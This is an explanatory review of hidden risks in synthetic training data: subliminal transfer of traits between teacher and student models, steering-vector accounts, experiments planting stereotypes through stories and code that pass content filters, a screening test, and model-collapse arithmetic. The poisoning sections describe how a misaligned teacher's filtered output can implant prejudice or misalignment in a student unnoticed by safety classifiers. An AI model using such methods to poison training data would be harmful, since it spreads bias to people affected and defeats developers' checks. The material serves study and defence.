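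Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, show how subliminal learning follows from this. A list of numbers that the teacher wrote under the owl prompt is, on average, slightly more probable with that prompt than without it. Its ψ therefore points slightly in the direction from φ(no prompt) to φ(owl prompt). Fine-tuning on these lists makes them more probable without any prompt, mainly by shifting φ(no prompt) in the same direction. The student then behaves as if it had the owl prompt.

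The signal in each list can be tiny. If every list were only 1% more probable under the owl prompt, 10,000 lists together would be about 10⁴³ times more probable (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A person reading a few lists would notice nothing, but training adds up the evidence from all of them.

The theory also predicts that ordinary data can have such effects, even if no teacher wrote it. Aden-Ali and colleagues took existing datasets of paired answers, with one marked as better, and selected the pairs that fitted a target behaviour slightly more than the rest. Students trained on the selected pairs took on the behaviour. Some answered in a language that did not occur in the data, and others adopted the persona of an evil ruler. Unlike the owl experiment, this method requires someone to choose the examples, so it could serve as a form of poisoning.

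A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the values it computes while processing text, to change its behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output.

They tested this by intervening in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the system prompt and added only the vector, students still acquired the preference. Undoing the change along the learned vector in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. The token explanations mostly lack causal tests like these.

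The account also helps predict which traits will pass on. Across 16 animals, the better a vector worked when the researchers added it directly to a model, the more strongly students acquired the preference. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not work at all, and none of those preferences passed to students.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several explanations on the same data. They trained students on output from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, animals, cities or trees, and measured how much the probability of each of the 30 answers rose in each student. They then correlated different measurements with the pattern of increases, where 1 would be a perfect match.

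| Measurement | Correlation with what students learned (12 settings) |
|---|---|
| Effect of adding the teacher's steering vector to the original model | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| Similarity between the changes that two traits cause in the teacher's output | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Information in the numbers most closely linked to a trait | −0.13 to 0.44 |

The linked-token measurement has the weakest correlation, which is close to zero in most settings. The first two results fit the steering account and the idea that many small shifts in the output add up. But these results are correlations, so they do not show that a single steering vector is the whole mechanism.

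Hadley and Gultepe made some teachers with a system prompt and others with a steering vector. Students of the steered teachers learned to copy the vector at the same layer of the network where the researchers had added it. Students of the prompted teachers acquired the preference without learning anything that resembled the vector. This conflicts with the findings of Blank and colleagues, and part of the conflict may come from the choice of vector. Blank and colleagues measured the change that the system prompt itself caused, while Hadley and Gultepe derived their vector from requests to talk about an animal. This difference cannot fully explain the conflict, because Hadley and Gultepe also tried to learn a new vector directly from the prompted teachers' numbers, and it did not pass on the preference. The two teams also mostly used different models, which may matter.

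Researchers also disagree about whether the signal has any meaning. A model that favours cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe reasoned that random noise in the parameters would obscure such associations, so they added noise to a model before making both teacher and student from it. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They conclude that accidental connections inside the model carry much of the signal, and that similar traits, such as favouring lions or tigers, need not produce similar data.

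Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait, and in 56% an answer from the same group, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region, gained more. The connection between owls and particular numbers may be accidental, but related traits seem to share it. A test for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss what the student has learned.

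### When teacher and student are different models

Most of the evidence for subliminal learning comes from teachers and students that share a base model, meaning the model before any prompt or fine-tuning. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". For instance, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same earlier model.

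Blank and colleagues found that a vector from one model helped that model predict its own number lists, but vectors from OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists. On the steering account, this is because different models represent the same idea in different ways, so the traces an idea leaves in one model's numbers don't convey it to another model.

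Two results seem to contradict this limit. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov and colleagues (2025) passed positive sentiment about New York City, Catholicism and Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. But Gisler and colleagues report that the text still contained associations with these subjects after filtering, so the student models may have learned from its content in the ordinary way.

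The preference pairs that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected are harder to dismiss because their effects were not limited to one model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how pairs chosen with a small OLMo model also changed four others, including Llama and Qwen. The assumption behind log-linearity, that different models represent questions and responses in roughly the same way, allows for this. That assumption may hold much better for ordinary language than for random numbers.

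The limit still rules out accidental transfer in many common uses of synthetic data. The K2-Horizon models, for example, did not start from the parameters of the models that wrote their synthetic data, so hidden preferences should mostly not have transferred. The risk is greater when a company trains a model on that model's own output, or uses one version of a model to write data for another version built on the same base.

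It is also unclear how complex a trait can be and still pass on this way. Apart from misalignment, researchers have mostly tested favourite animals, trees and colours. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues call these traits simplistic and want further research on complex ones.

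## Social bias in synthetic data, accidental and planted

A model's social biases can harm people when it sorts job applications or answers questions about a crime. Synthetic data can strengthen these biases by accident, because models tend to over-produce whatever is already common. An attacker may also be able to plant a chosen stereotype through text that never mentions the group concerned.

### How common cases crowd out rare ones

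Suppose a model begins 70% of its biographies of engineers with "He" and 30% with "She". Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, a setting that makes likely words likelier still. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.8, the share of women becomes:

0.3^1.25 ÷ (0.3^1.25 + 0.7^1.25) ≈ 0.26

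If the next model learns this share exactly and generates text at the same temperature, the share falls to 21%. After five rounds it is 7%. A profession with equal numbers of men and women would stay balanced, apart from random variation, so the effect exaggerates existing imbalances.

At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model would on average keep the share at 30%. *Data Feedback Loops* similarly concludes, in general terms, that how much a bias grows depends closely on whether the model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

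### Bias over several rounds of training

In an early test, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (*Fairness Feedback Loops*, 2024) trained each image generator on the pictures its predecessor had made. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the minority gender group eventually fell to 0% of the generated images.

Results differed on other datasets. With coloured digits, the images drifted towards a shape like an 8, while the two colour groups stayed about equal in size. With FairFace, a set of face images chosen to balance race and gender, image quality fell but the groups kept their shares. This makes it hard to predict which group will lose share. The researchers call their set-up a worst case because all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding model. Adding real images slowed the losses considerably.

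They also found that a developer could easily miss the damage. In one version, each classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier had assigned. The new classifier was almost 100% accurate and treated the groups equally when judged against those labels, but it had become less accurate and less fair when judged against the original ones.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar test on text. They trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions, and then retrained it five times on biographies it had generated. In one version, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so people had written nearly half of the text. In the other, it received three real biographies as examples and wrote a complete one for a given profession.

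To measure bias, they gave the model new human-written biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one. For each of the 28 professions, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. They squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large differences extra weight.

| Round | Human text only | Model completes real openings | Model writes whole biographies |
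|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | Not reported | 19.4 | 13.5 |

When the model completed real openings, the gap grew by about 6 points, well beyond the 2-point variation with human text. Nurses and attorneys account for about two thirds of the growth in the squared gaps. The model increasingly misclassified male nurses as physicians and female attorneys as paralegals. It recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses at the start, and 43 points less often after five rounds. For some other professions, such as rappers, the gap shrank.

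The bias more likely grew through what the model wrote about men and women than through a fall in the number of women. The first 30 tokens of a biography usually show whether its subject is a man or a woman, so the model had little chance to change the balance.

When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap rose and then returned almost to where it began. By then the model had also become much worse in general, scoring 24.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is about what guessing would give. A narrow gap can therefore mean that a model performs about equally badly for everyone. When Proskurina and colleagues restarted training from an earlier version of the model in each round, the model kept more of its general ability, and the gap still ended at about 18 or 19.

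They argue that bias rises before other signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, because the gap widened by about 3 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. Later losses on MMLU are harder to interpret, since the model trained only on human text also fell from 42.1% to 34.6%. Repeatedly retraining a small model on the same narrow subject seems to cause much of the decline by itself.

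Other measures of bias gave mixed results. In the version with real openings, the model's score doubled on SoFA, which measures how strongly a model associates stereotypes with particular groups. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a nearly identical one, the rate fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, with some higher values in between. The experiment gives good evidence that this model became worse at recognising people in unexpected jobs, but weaker evidence that it became more prejudiced in general.

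### When a small group is described badly

A generator can preserve a minority's share of a dataset and still describe its members less accurately than the majority's. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, using American census records with about ten times as many white people as Black people. They used statistical generators for tables, not language models.

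For each pair of attributes, they compared how often each combination of values occurred in the real and synthetic records. The error is the percentage of records that would have to move to another combination for the frequencies to match. The table gives the average error for a method called AIM, without the noise it normally adds to protect privacy.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
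|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator for everyone | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| A separate generator for each group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

After one round, the records of Black people were more than three times as far from reality as those of white people. This is partly because a small group provides fewer examples. A shared generator also can represent only some of the relationships between attributes, and these tend to be the ones that fit the majority. Using separate generators for each group removed most of this second problem.

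With strong privacy protection, separate generators barely helped, because the same amount of noise distorts a small group's statistics more. More accurate records also did not always make better training data. Andrey and colleagues trained income classifiers on the synthetic records and measured the drop in how well they ranked people, compared with classifiers trained on real records. With AIM, separate generators roughly halved the drop for Black women but left it about the same for Black men. With MST, a simpler method, separate generators doubled the drop for Black men.

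*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) links the bias that models inherit from synthetic data partly to mismatches between a model's answers and the values of people in different cultures, and to uneven generation across groups.

### Filling gaps with synthetic data

Developers can also use a generator to correct an imbalance deliberately. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes penalising the generator during training whenever groups receive a favourable outcome, such as a high income, at different rates. The generator then learns to produce records that have more equal outcomes but otherwise resemble the originals. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) warns that such corrections can make the data considerably less useful, so removing a bias completely may not be desirable.

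Wyllie and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, filling each training batch, as far as possible, with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. In the tests where each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels, this reduced unfairness on three of the four datasets.

Sampling failed with FairFace because the first generator produced too few usable faces from six of the seven racial groups, and sampling could not make up the shortfall. Balancing the generators' own training data preserved more of the minority groups, but it also passed those groups' images through the generators more often, which could make the images deteriorate faster.

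A dataset can look balanced without representing each group well. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) call one version of this problem in facial recognition "diversity-washing". A developer could add thousands of synthetic faces depicting a neglected group and still have a system that fails on real members of that group. Only a test on real people's data, with separate results for each group, would show whether the extra images helped.

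### Stories and code that carry a stereotype

Accidental bias is present in the content, so someone could find it by counting the male engineers. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and computer code could carry a chosen stereotype without mentioning the group it concerns, which would be a targeted form of subliminal learning.

The researchers used a misaligned teacher model, which readily wrote material that an ordinary model might refuse. Its system prompt stated a stereotype as fact, for example that poor people are poor because they are lazy. The teacher then responded to ordinary requests for stories or code. A keyword filter removed every answer that named the group, and a second model removed answers that referred to it indirectly. They fine-tuned ordinary chatbots on the remaining answers. For stories, this left at most 3,700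 examples per stereotype.

They measured the result with BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. They used the questions that do not give enough information for an answer. One might mention two people of different religions and ask who planted a bomb, with no evidence against either. The correct answer is always "unknown". If S is the number of answers that fit the stereotype and A the number that go against it, the bias score is:

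(S − A) ÷ (S + A) × (1 − share answered "unknown") × 100

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them with "unknown", 30 with the stereotyped choice and 10 with the opposite choice. The first part is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, and the second is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4, so the score is 20. This equals the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite answers, per 100 questions. A score of zero can mean that the model always correctly answered "unknown", or that it wrongly picked the stereotyped and opposite choices equally often.

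The table shows how much the score rose after training on stories from a teacher of the student's own model family.

| Planted stereotype | Llama (8 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) | OLMo (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims as dangerous | 46.3 | 35.4 | 26.8 |
| Poor people as lazy | 21.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Black people as athletic rather than intelligent | 16.6 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| Men as better leaders | 16.0 | 20.6 | 22.3 |

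Code had a smaller effect, with average increases of 15.8 points for Llama, 5.5 for OLMo and 2.5 for Mistral. All these figures make the attack look somewhat more effective, because they come from whichever stage of training gave the largest increase. Llama's increase for the stereotype about poor people, for instance, was 21.9 points after three passes through the data but 14.7 after six.

The bias mostly affected the chosen group. When Llama's score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points, its average for other religious groups fell by 3.0. The bias also appeared in free-form answers. Before training, another model judged that about a fifth of Llama's answers to questions about these groups were biased. After training, that share rose by 26 percentage points for religion, 50 for race and 62 for poverty.

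Cho and colleagues also tried to plant claims that contradict common stereotypes, such as that poor people are diligent. These claims raised the share of answers judged biased by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The researchers take these small increases as evidence that the method can plant new biases as well as expose old ones. But the much larger increases for familiar stereotypes suggest that it works mainly by strengthening associations the model learned in pretraining. An attacker may therefore find it much easier to revive a familiar prejudice than to create a new one.

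### How harmless the text was

Two models built to detect unsafe content screened about 30,000 of the training examples. One flagged 85 and the other 425. The researchers read the flagged examples classed as hateful or unethical, and none expressed the planted stereotype. A developer who relied on such detectors would have kept nearly all of the data.

However, the stories still contained some objectionable material, because the filters screened only for references to one group. One answer advised a horror writer to build a story on stereotypes about ethnic groups. Another responded to a request for a short nature poem by recommending Adolf Hitler's paintings for inspiration. Such examples could directly explain some of the increase, but they seem too rare and too unrelated to explain a large rise for one particular group. This explanation is less plausible for code, which has no characters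 or plot, but the effects of code were also smaller.

### What the effect depends on

Cho and colleagues separated the teacher's influence from the prompt's. The table gives the average change in Llama's bias score across the four stereotypes, for students trained on stories.

| Teacher | No biased prompt | Biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.9 | −3.4 |
| Misaligned | +4.7 | +21.6 |

With code, the ordinary teacher lowered the score by 7.9 points. The researchers conclude that ordinary synthetic data tends to reduce bias, but the table supports only a narrower claim. The negative figures seem to come from ordinary teachers given the biased prompt, while ordinary stories written without it left the score almost unchanged. A teacher with intact safety training may resist a prejudice in its instructions and pass on some of that resistance.

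The researchers also attribute about 78% of the full effect to the prompt, because adding it raised the effect from 4.7 to 21.6 points. But the same prompt lowered the score when the teacher was ordinary, so it doesn't account for a fixed share of the effect. The attack needs both parts, which is mildly reassuring about accidents, since a company that generates data with an ordinary, well-tested model is missing one of them.

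The student's model family mattered too. Mistral's average score rose by 19.3 points after three passes through stories from a Mistral teacher, but by only 6.6 with stories from a Llama teacher. OLMo's rose by 13.5 points with an OLMo teacher's stories and fell by 2.7 with a Llama teacher's. This fits the evidence that hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base.

The stereotype about Muslims was an exception. Llama's stories raised the score for it by 23.17 points in both Mistral and Qwen3-32B. A coincidence is a plausible explanation for the match, rather than a copying mistake, because both figures also appear in the detailed results. Scores for this group also move in steps of about 1.22 points, which implies a test of only 82 questions and makes identical changes more likely.

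Qwen3-32B's increase was about twice the 11.0 points that stories from its own model family produced, perhaps because the Llama teacher wrote more freely about religion. For the other three stereotypes, the increases were only 0.4 to 3.4 points. Before training, Qwen3-32B had answered "unknown" to at least 94% of the questions, compared with 30–40% for Llama. Developers cannot rely on a mismatch between the teacher's and student's model families for protection, but the one large effect across families was measured on a small set of questions about a single group.

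### Mathematics and general ability

Worked solutions to mathematics problems did not pass on the stereotypes. The largest increase was 2.5 points, and Llama's scores fell by 4 to 27 points. Cho and colleagues suggest that mathematics allows a teacher model too few choices in what it writes. Stories allow many choices of words, characters and events, and code allows some choices of style.

That explanation may be right, but the test does not establish it. The records for the mathematics data list teachers with 70 and 32 billion parameters, while the students had 7 to 14 billion, so the teachers and students did not start from the same parameters. That difference could have weakened the effect in any subject. In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, correct mathematics solutions did pass on general misalignment.

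The researchers also report that students kept their general abilities, which would make the attack hard to notice. In their results, scores on tests of science, arithmetic and programming changed by −0.12 to +0.05 percentage points. Some of these changes are implausibly small. The programming test, MBPP, has fewer than 1,000 problems, so getting a single additional problem right or wrong changes the score by at least 0.1 points, yet the reported changes on it are 0.03 to 0.05.

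The figures may be fractions instead of percentage points, unless they are averages over many runs. If they are fractions, Llama lost 12 percentage points on science questions and 9 on arithmetic, and a developer who ran ordinary tests would probably notice the drop. Until someone checks the units, it is uncertain whether the attack leaves the model's abilities intact.

### Testing a dataset for a suspected prejudice

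Cho and colleagues also propose a way to screen a dataset before training. It builds on Aden-Ali and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning, which implies that stories a teacher wrote under a prejudiced prompt should be slightly more probable given the same prejudice.

For each example, the developer measures the difference:

log P(answer | request, suspected prejudice) − log P(answer | request)

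The average over the whole dataset measures how well the prejudice predicts the text. Any extra sentence in the prompt can change the probabilities, so the developer repeats the measurement with 20 neutral sentences of the same form. For the sentence "Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous", one control was "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable". The test flags the dataset if the prejudice scores more than three standard deviations above the average control.

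The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 clean ones.

| Planted stereotype | Biased datasets flagged | Average rise in bias score, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims as dangerous | 6 of 6 | 23.0 |
| Black people as athletic rather than intelligent | 5 of 6 | 9.5 |
| Poor people as lazy | 3 of 6 | 10.7 |
| Men as better leaders | 1 of 6 | 13.5 |

The researchers say that stronger biases were easier to detect, but this holds only for the stereotype about Muslims. The stereotype about men produced the second-largest rise in bias and was the hardest to find. OLMo's stories with that stereotype raised its bias score by 22.3 points but scored only 1.2 standard deviations above the controls, so a dataset that passes the test may still do considerable harm.

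Twelve clean datasets are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A test that wrongly flagged 20% of clean datasets would still flag none of the twelve about 7% of the time. All twelve contained stories, so the false alarm rate for code is unknown.

The test finds only the prejudices that the developer thinks to check for. A check for hostility to Muslims won't detect a stereotype of women or a bias against a particular company. Testing for more biases also produces more false alarms. If clean data should cross the threshold less than once in 200 tests, testing for 1,000 biases could produce up to five false alarms on average.

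The developer also needs to calculate the probabilities with a model from the same family as the one that wrote the text, as the experiment did. When a model from another family calculated them, some clean datasets scored as high as 6.15, about twice the threshold, because the writing style itself was improbable under that model. A company that downloads a dataset often does not know which model wrote it, and without that information it could not tell a planted prejudice from an unfamiliar style.

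## Model collapse: the experiments and the arithmetic

Rare cases can disappear from training data even when nobody has poisoned it and the teacher model has no bias. Each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output, and anything missing from that sample is lost to the next model. Researchers have demonstrated this with small language models and image generators, and simple arithmetic shows how fast it can happen.

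### A language model trained on its predecessor's text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a series of small language models, each after the first on text generated by the one before. They first fine-tuned OPT-125m, an open model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave this model every 64-token passage in the collection and had it generate the next 64 tokens, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and continued this process for nine generations after the first model. They repeated the whole series five times.

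In one version, the later models trained only on synthetic text. In the other, 10% of each model's training data came from the original articles.

The researchers measured each model's perplexity on human-written articles, where lower is better. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the figures for the last generation.

| Model | No original text kept | 10% original text kept |
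|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m before fine-tuning | 115 | 115 |
| First model, trained on human text | 34 | 34 |
| Ninth generation after it | 53 | 37 |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Even the ninth model trained only on synthetic text predicted Wikipedia articles far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

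The *Nature* article describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, not from 20 to 28, since the first model already had a perplexity of 34. An *Author Correction* (2025) changed one symbol in the article's theory but none of its results.

Models in the 10% version also went through their training data ten times, compared with five in the other version, so the original human text may not explain the whole difference in results.

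To find out what kind of text was disappearing, the researchers used the first model to score everything the later models wrote. The first model assigned a high probability to a growing share of this text, which suggests that unusual content was becoming rarer. But some of the later text was so improbable that the first model would never have produced it. Shumailov and colleagues attribute this to errors that built up over the generations.

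In one example, the models were given a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model continued it with a muddled account of revival architecture. The fifth-generation model wrote a long list of languages. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails, though only the black-tailed and white-tailed ones exist.

Small language models often repeat themselves, so the team ran the experiment again with a penalty for repeated phrases. The models then did even worse, with perplexity about twice as high as in the original experiment.

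Some of the loss of variety probably came from the way the models generated text rather than from repeated training. They used beam search, which compares several possible continuations and picks a highly probable one, instead of drawing each word at random according to its probability. Like a temperature below 1, beam search favours common wording.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to finite samples, limited models and imperfect training.

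Model collapse happens mainly because samples are finite. Any dataset leaves out some of what a model could have written, and the next model can't learn what was left out. This error would disappear only if the sample were infinitely large.

A model may also be too simple for its data. Suppose the data form two separate clusters, but the model can represent only one. It may place that cluster between the two, where there are no real examples. By itself, this error occurs only once, because the next model trains on the first model's output, a single cluster that it can represent perfectly.

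Imperfect training can distort the result even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The training method may favour some solutions over others, or it may optimise not quite the right quantity.

These errors can offset or reinforce one another. A more flexible model can represent rare cases better, but it can also learn random quirks of its sample and pass them on to the next model.

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the *Nature* article, reports tests of simpler models over more rounds. A model of two clusters had clearly distorted them after 50 rounds and shrunk them almost to a point after 2,000. A generator of handwritten digits was blending different digits by round 20. But the paper reports only early signs of collapse in the fine-tuned language models.

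### The same loop with images

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found a similar decline in image generators. MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease. Unlike in the language experiment, every model was trained from scratch. The main tests used StyleGAN2 to generate images of faces and a diffusion model to generate handwritten digits.

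The researchers measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and variety by recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce. When each model trained only on its predecessor's images, both measures fell within five generations. Faint cross-hatched marks on the generated faces grew stronger with each generation. The generated digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

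People who generate images usually pick the best ones or use a setting that keeps the generator close to typical images. When Alemohammad and colleagues added such a setting, quality held up but variety fell faster than without it. After ten generations, the diffusion model still produced clear digits, but hardly more than one version of each.

Alemohammad and colleagues say the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues don't have this kind of bias. That seems wrong for the language models, because those experiments used beam search, which also makes output less varied and more typical.

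Two other experimental loops included real images. Keeping the same real images in every round slowed the decline but did not stop it. Adding enough new real images each round prevented it. In that case, a modest amount of synthetic data could help, because it carried over information from the real images that earlier models were trained on.

### How a bell curve narrows

The effect of finite samples is easiest to calculate for a normal distribution, or bell curve. It has only two parameters, the mean (its centre) and the variance (a measure of its spread). Suppose someone fits a bell curve to 100 samples, draws 100 new samples from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and so on.

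The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This estimate is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. If the true mean is 0 and the only samples are 1 and 3, the average squared distance is 5 from the true mean but only 1 from the samples' own mean of 2.

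With n samples, the estimate is on average (n − 1) ÷ n of the true variance. After k rounds, this gives:

expected variance = original variance × ((n − 1) ÷ n)ᵏ

With 100 samples, each round multiplies the variance by 0.99. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the original variance is left (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Extreme values disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. In the original curve, 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. In a curve with the same mean and 37% of the variance, only about 0.1% lie that far out.

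Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance the same in every round, but the curve still collapses. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved this and plotted 25 runs with 100 samples per round. The spread tended to zero in every run.

This is possible because the errors compound from round to round. With 100 samples, the estimated variance is typically off by about 14%. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 98% of the original (1.14 × 0.86), so errors of equal size in both directions still reduce the variance. After 100 rounds with the corrected estimate, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance, but the average across runs is still 100% because the variance has grown a great deal in a few of them. With the uncorrected estimate, a typical run has only about 13%, and the average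 is 37%.

The mean also drifts, moving by about a tenth of the curve's current standard deviation each round. These steps become smaller as the curve narrows, so the mean eventually settles, usually at the wrong value. In the runs by Suresh and colleagues, it settled at a different value each time.

Collapse is much slower with larger samples. If each round used a million samples, the expected variance after 100 rounds would still be 99.99% of the original.

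Borji (2024), in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, also concludes that collapse is a statistical phenomenon and may be unavoidable. Whether it can be avoided depends on the kind of model. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simple neural networks whose successive generations can settle on a stable, structured dataset instead of getting worse.

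### How a rare case disappears

Suppose a model mentions a certain rare disease in 0.1% of the documents it writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of them. The chance that none of the documents mentions the disease is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the disease is missing from the training data, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in that data will never mention it, and neither will its successors unless someone adds outside data. The chance that the disease is missing matches the 37% in the bell-curve example because both calculations have the form (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 0.37 whenever n is large.

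If the disease survives the first round, it can still vanish in a later one. Suresh and colleagues derived a formula for the chance that a case survives k rounds. For a case that occurs m times in the original data and makes up only a small share of it, the chance is approximately:

1 − e^(−m × gₖ)

Here g₁ is 1, and each later value comes from the one before it: gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ). The formula gives these chances of survival:

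| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

The number of rounds a word is likely to last is therefore roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. Suresh and colleagues also tested this on WikiText-2, using models that only count short phrases and generating a million tokens per round. The number of different phrases fell about as fast as their theory predicted.

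They conclude that such models take a long time to forget when samples are large. This is true of common words, but in ordinary text many words, and most longer phrases, occur only once or twice. If each synthetic dataset is as large as the original, the first row of the table applies to a phrase that occurs once, however large the dataset is.

A reassuring calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues has the same problem. It counts the rounds until total collapse, when only a single outcome is left, but most phrases that occurred only once would be gone long before then. In this simple model, the number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

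Unlike a model that only counts phrases, a neural language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero and can combine words in ways it has not seen, so a lost phrase may return. But developers often generate text at a low temperature, which removes rare wording faster than random sampling does. The table shows how phrases are lost, but not how fast a commercial model would lose them.

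### Why average scores hide the damage

Rare cases hardly affect an average score because they make up so little of the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 10 concern rare subjects. After a round of training on synthetic data, a model's correct answers fall from 6 to 2 on the rare subjects and rise from 792 to 796 on the common ones. Its total is still 798, although it has lost two thirds of its correct answers on rare subjects.

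Counting the members of a rare category can also be misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on small pictures of clothes and accessories, with bags as the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

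The researchers randomly changed some of the synthetic images between rounds. This moved images of other items just inside the bag category and made real-looking bags less typical. A developer who checked only the number of bags would have seen no loss.

Several other measurements can reveal collapse earlier. Xie and Hu list falling entropy, fewer distinct phrases, higher probabilities for the most common tokens and worse results on rare subjects. They add that extra training data may also start to help less.

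Entropy is high when many outcomes are about equally likely:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The formula multiplies each outcome's probability p by its logarithm and adds the results. If a model gives four different answers equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one answer 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits.

Entropy shows a general loss of variety, but it too depends mostly on common cases. Losing an outcome that had a probability of 0.1% lowers entropy by only about 0.01 bits. Counting distinct phrases is more sensitive to such losses, because a phrase that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times. The developer has to compare equal amounts of text, since a longer text will contain more distinct phrases. Invented content, such as the blue-tailed jackrabbits, can also raise the count.

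The most direct way to check whether a model has lost rare content is to test it on real examples of rare subjects and report that score separately. The *Nature* article reports no such test for its language models. Its evidence for the loss is the growing share of highly probable text, which is indirect.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers disagree about whether model collapse is a serious threat partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on collapse and found eight definitions. Some concern a model's average error on real data, others concern the variety or accuracy of its output, and one concerns the benefit of additional data.

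The table compares these definitions with the language experiment in *Nature*. Schaeffer and colleagues judged the experiment against four of the definitions: unlimited growth in error, loss of whole categories, loss of rare cases, and invented content. The other entries follow from the published results.

| What counts as collapse | Did it happen in the language experiment? |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Unclear, because researchers often do not define "catastrophic" |
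| Average error rises at all | Yes |
| Average error grows without limit | No, it levelled off |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Variety seems to have fallen, but not to zero |
| Additional data helps less than it would with human text | Unknown, because the team did not vary the amount of data |
| Whole categories vanish or blur together | No, according to Schaeffer and colleagues |
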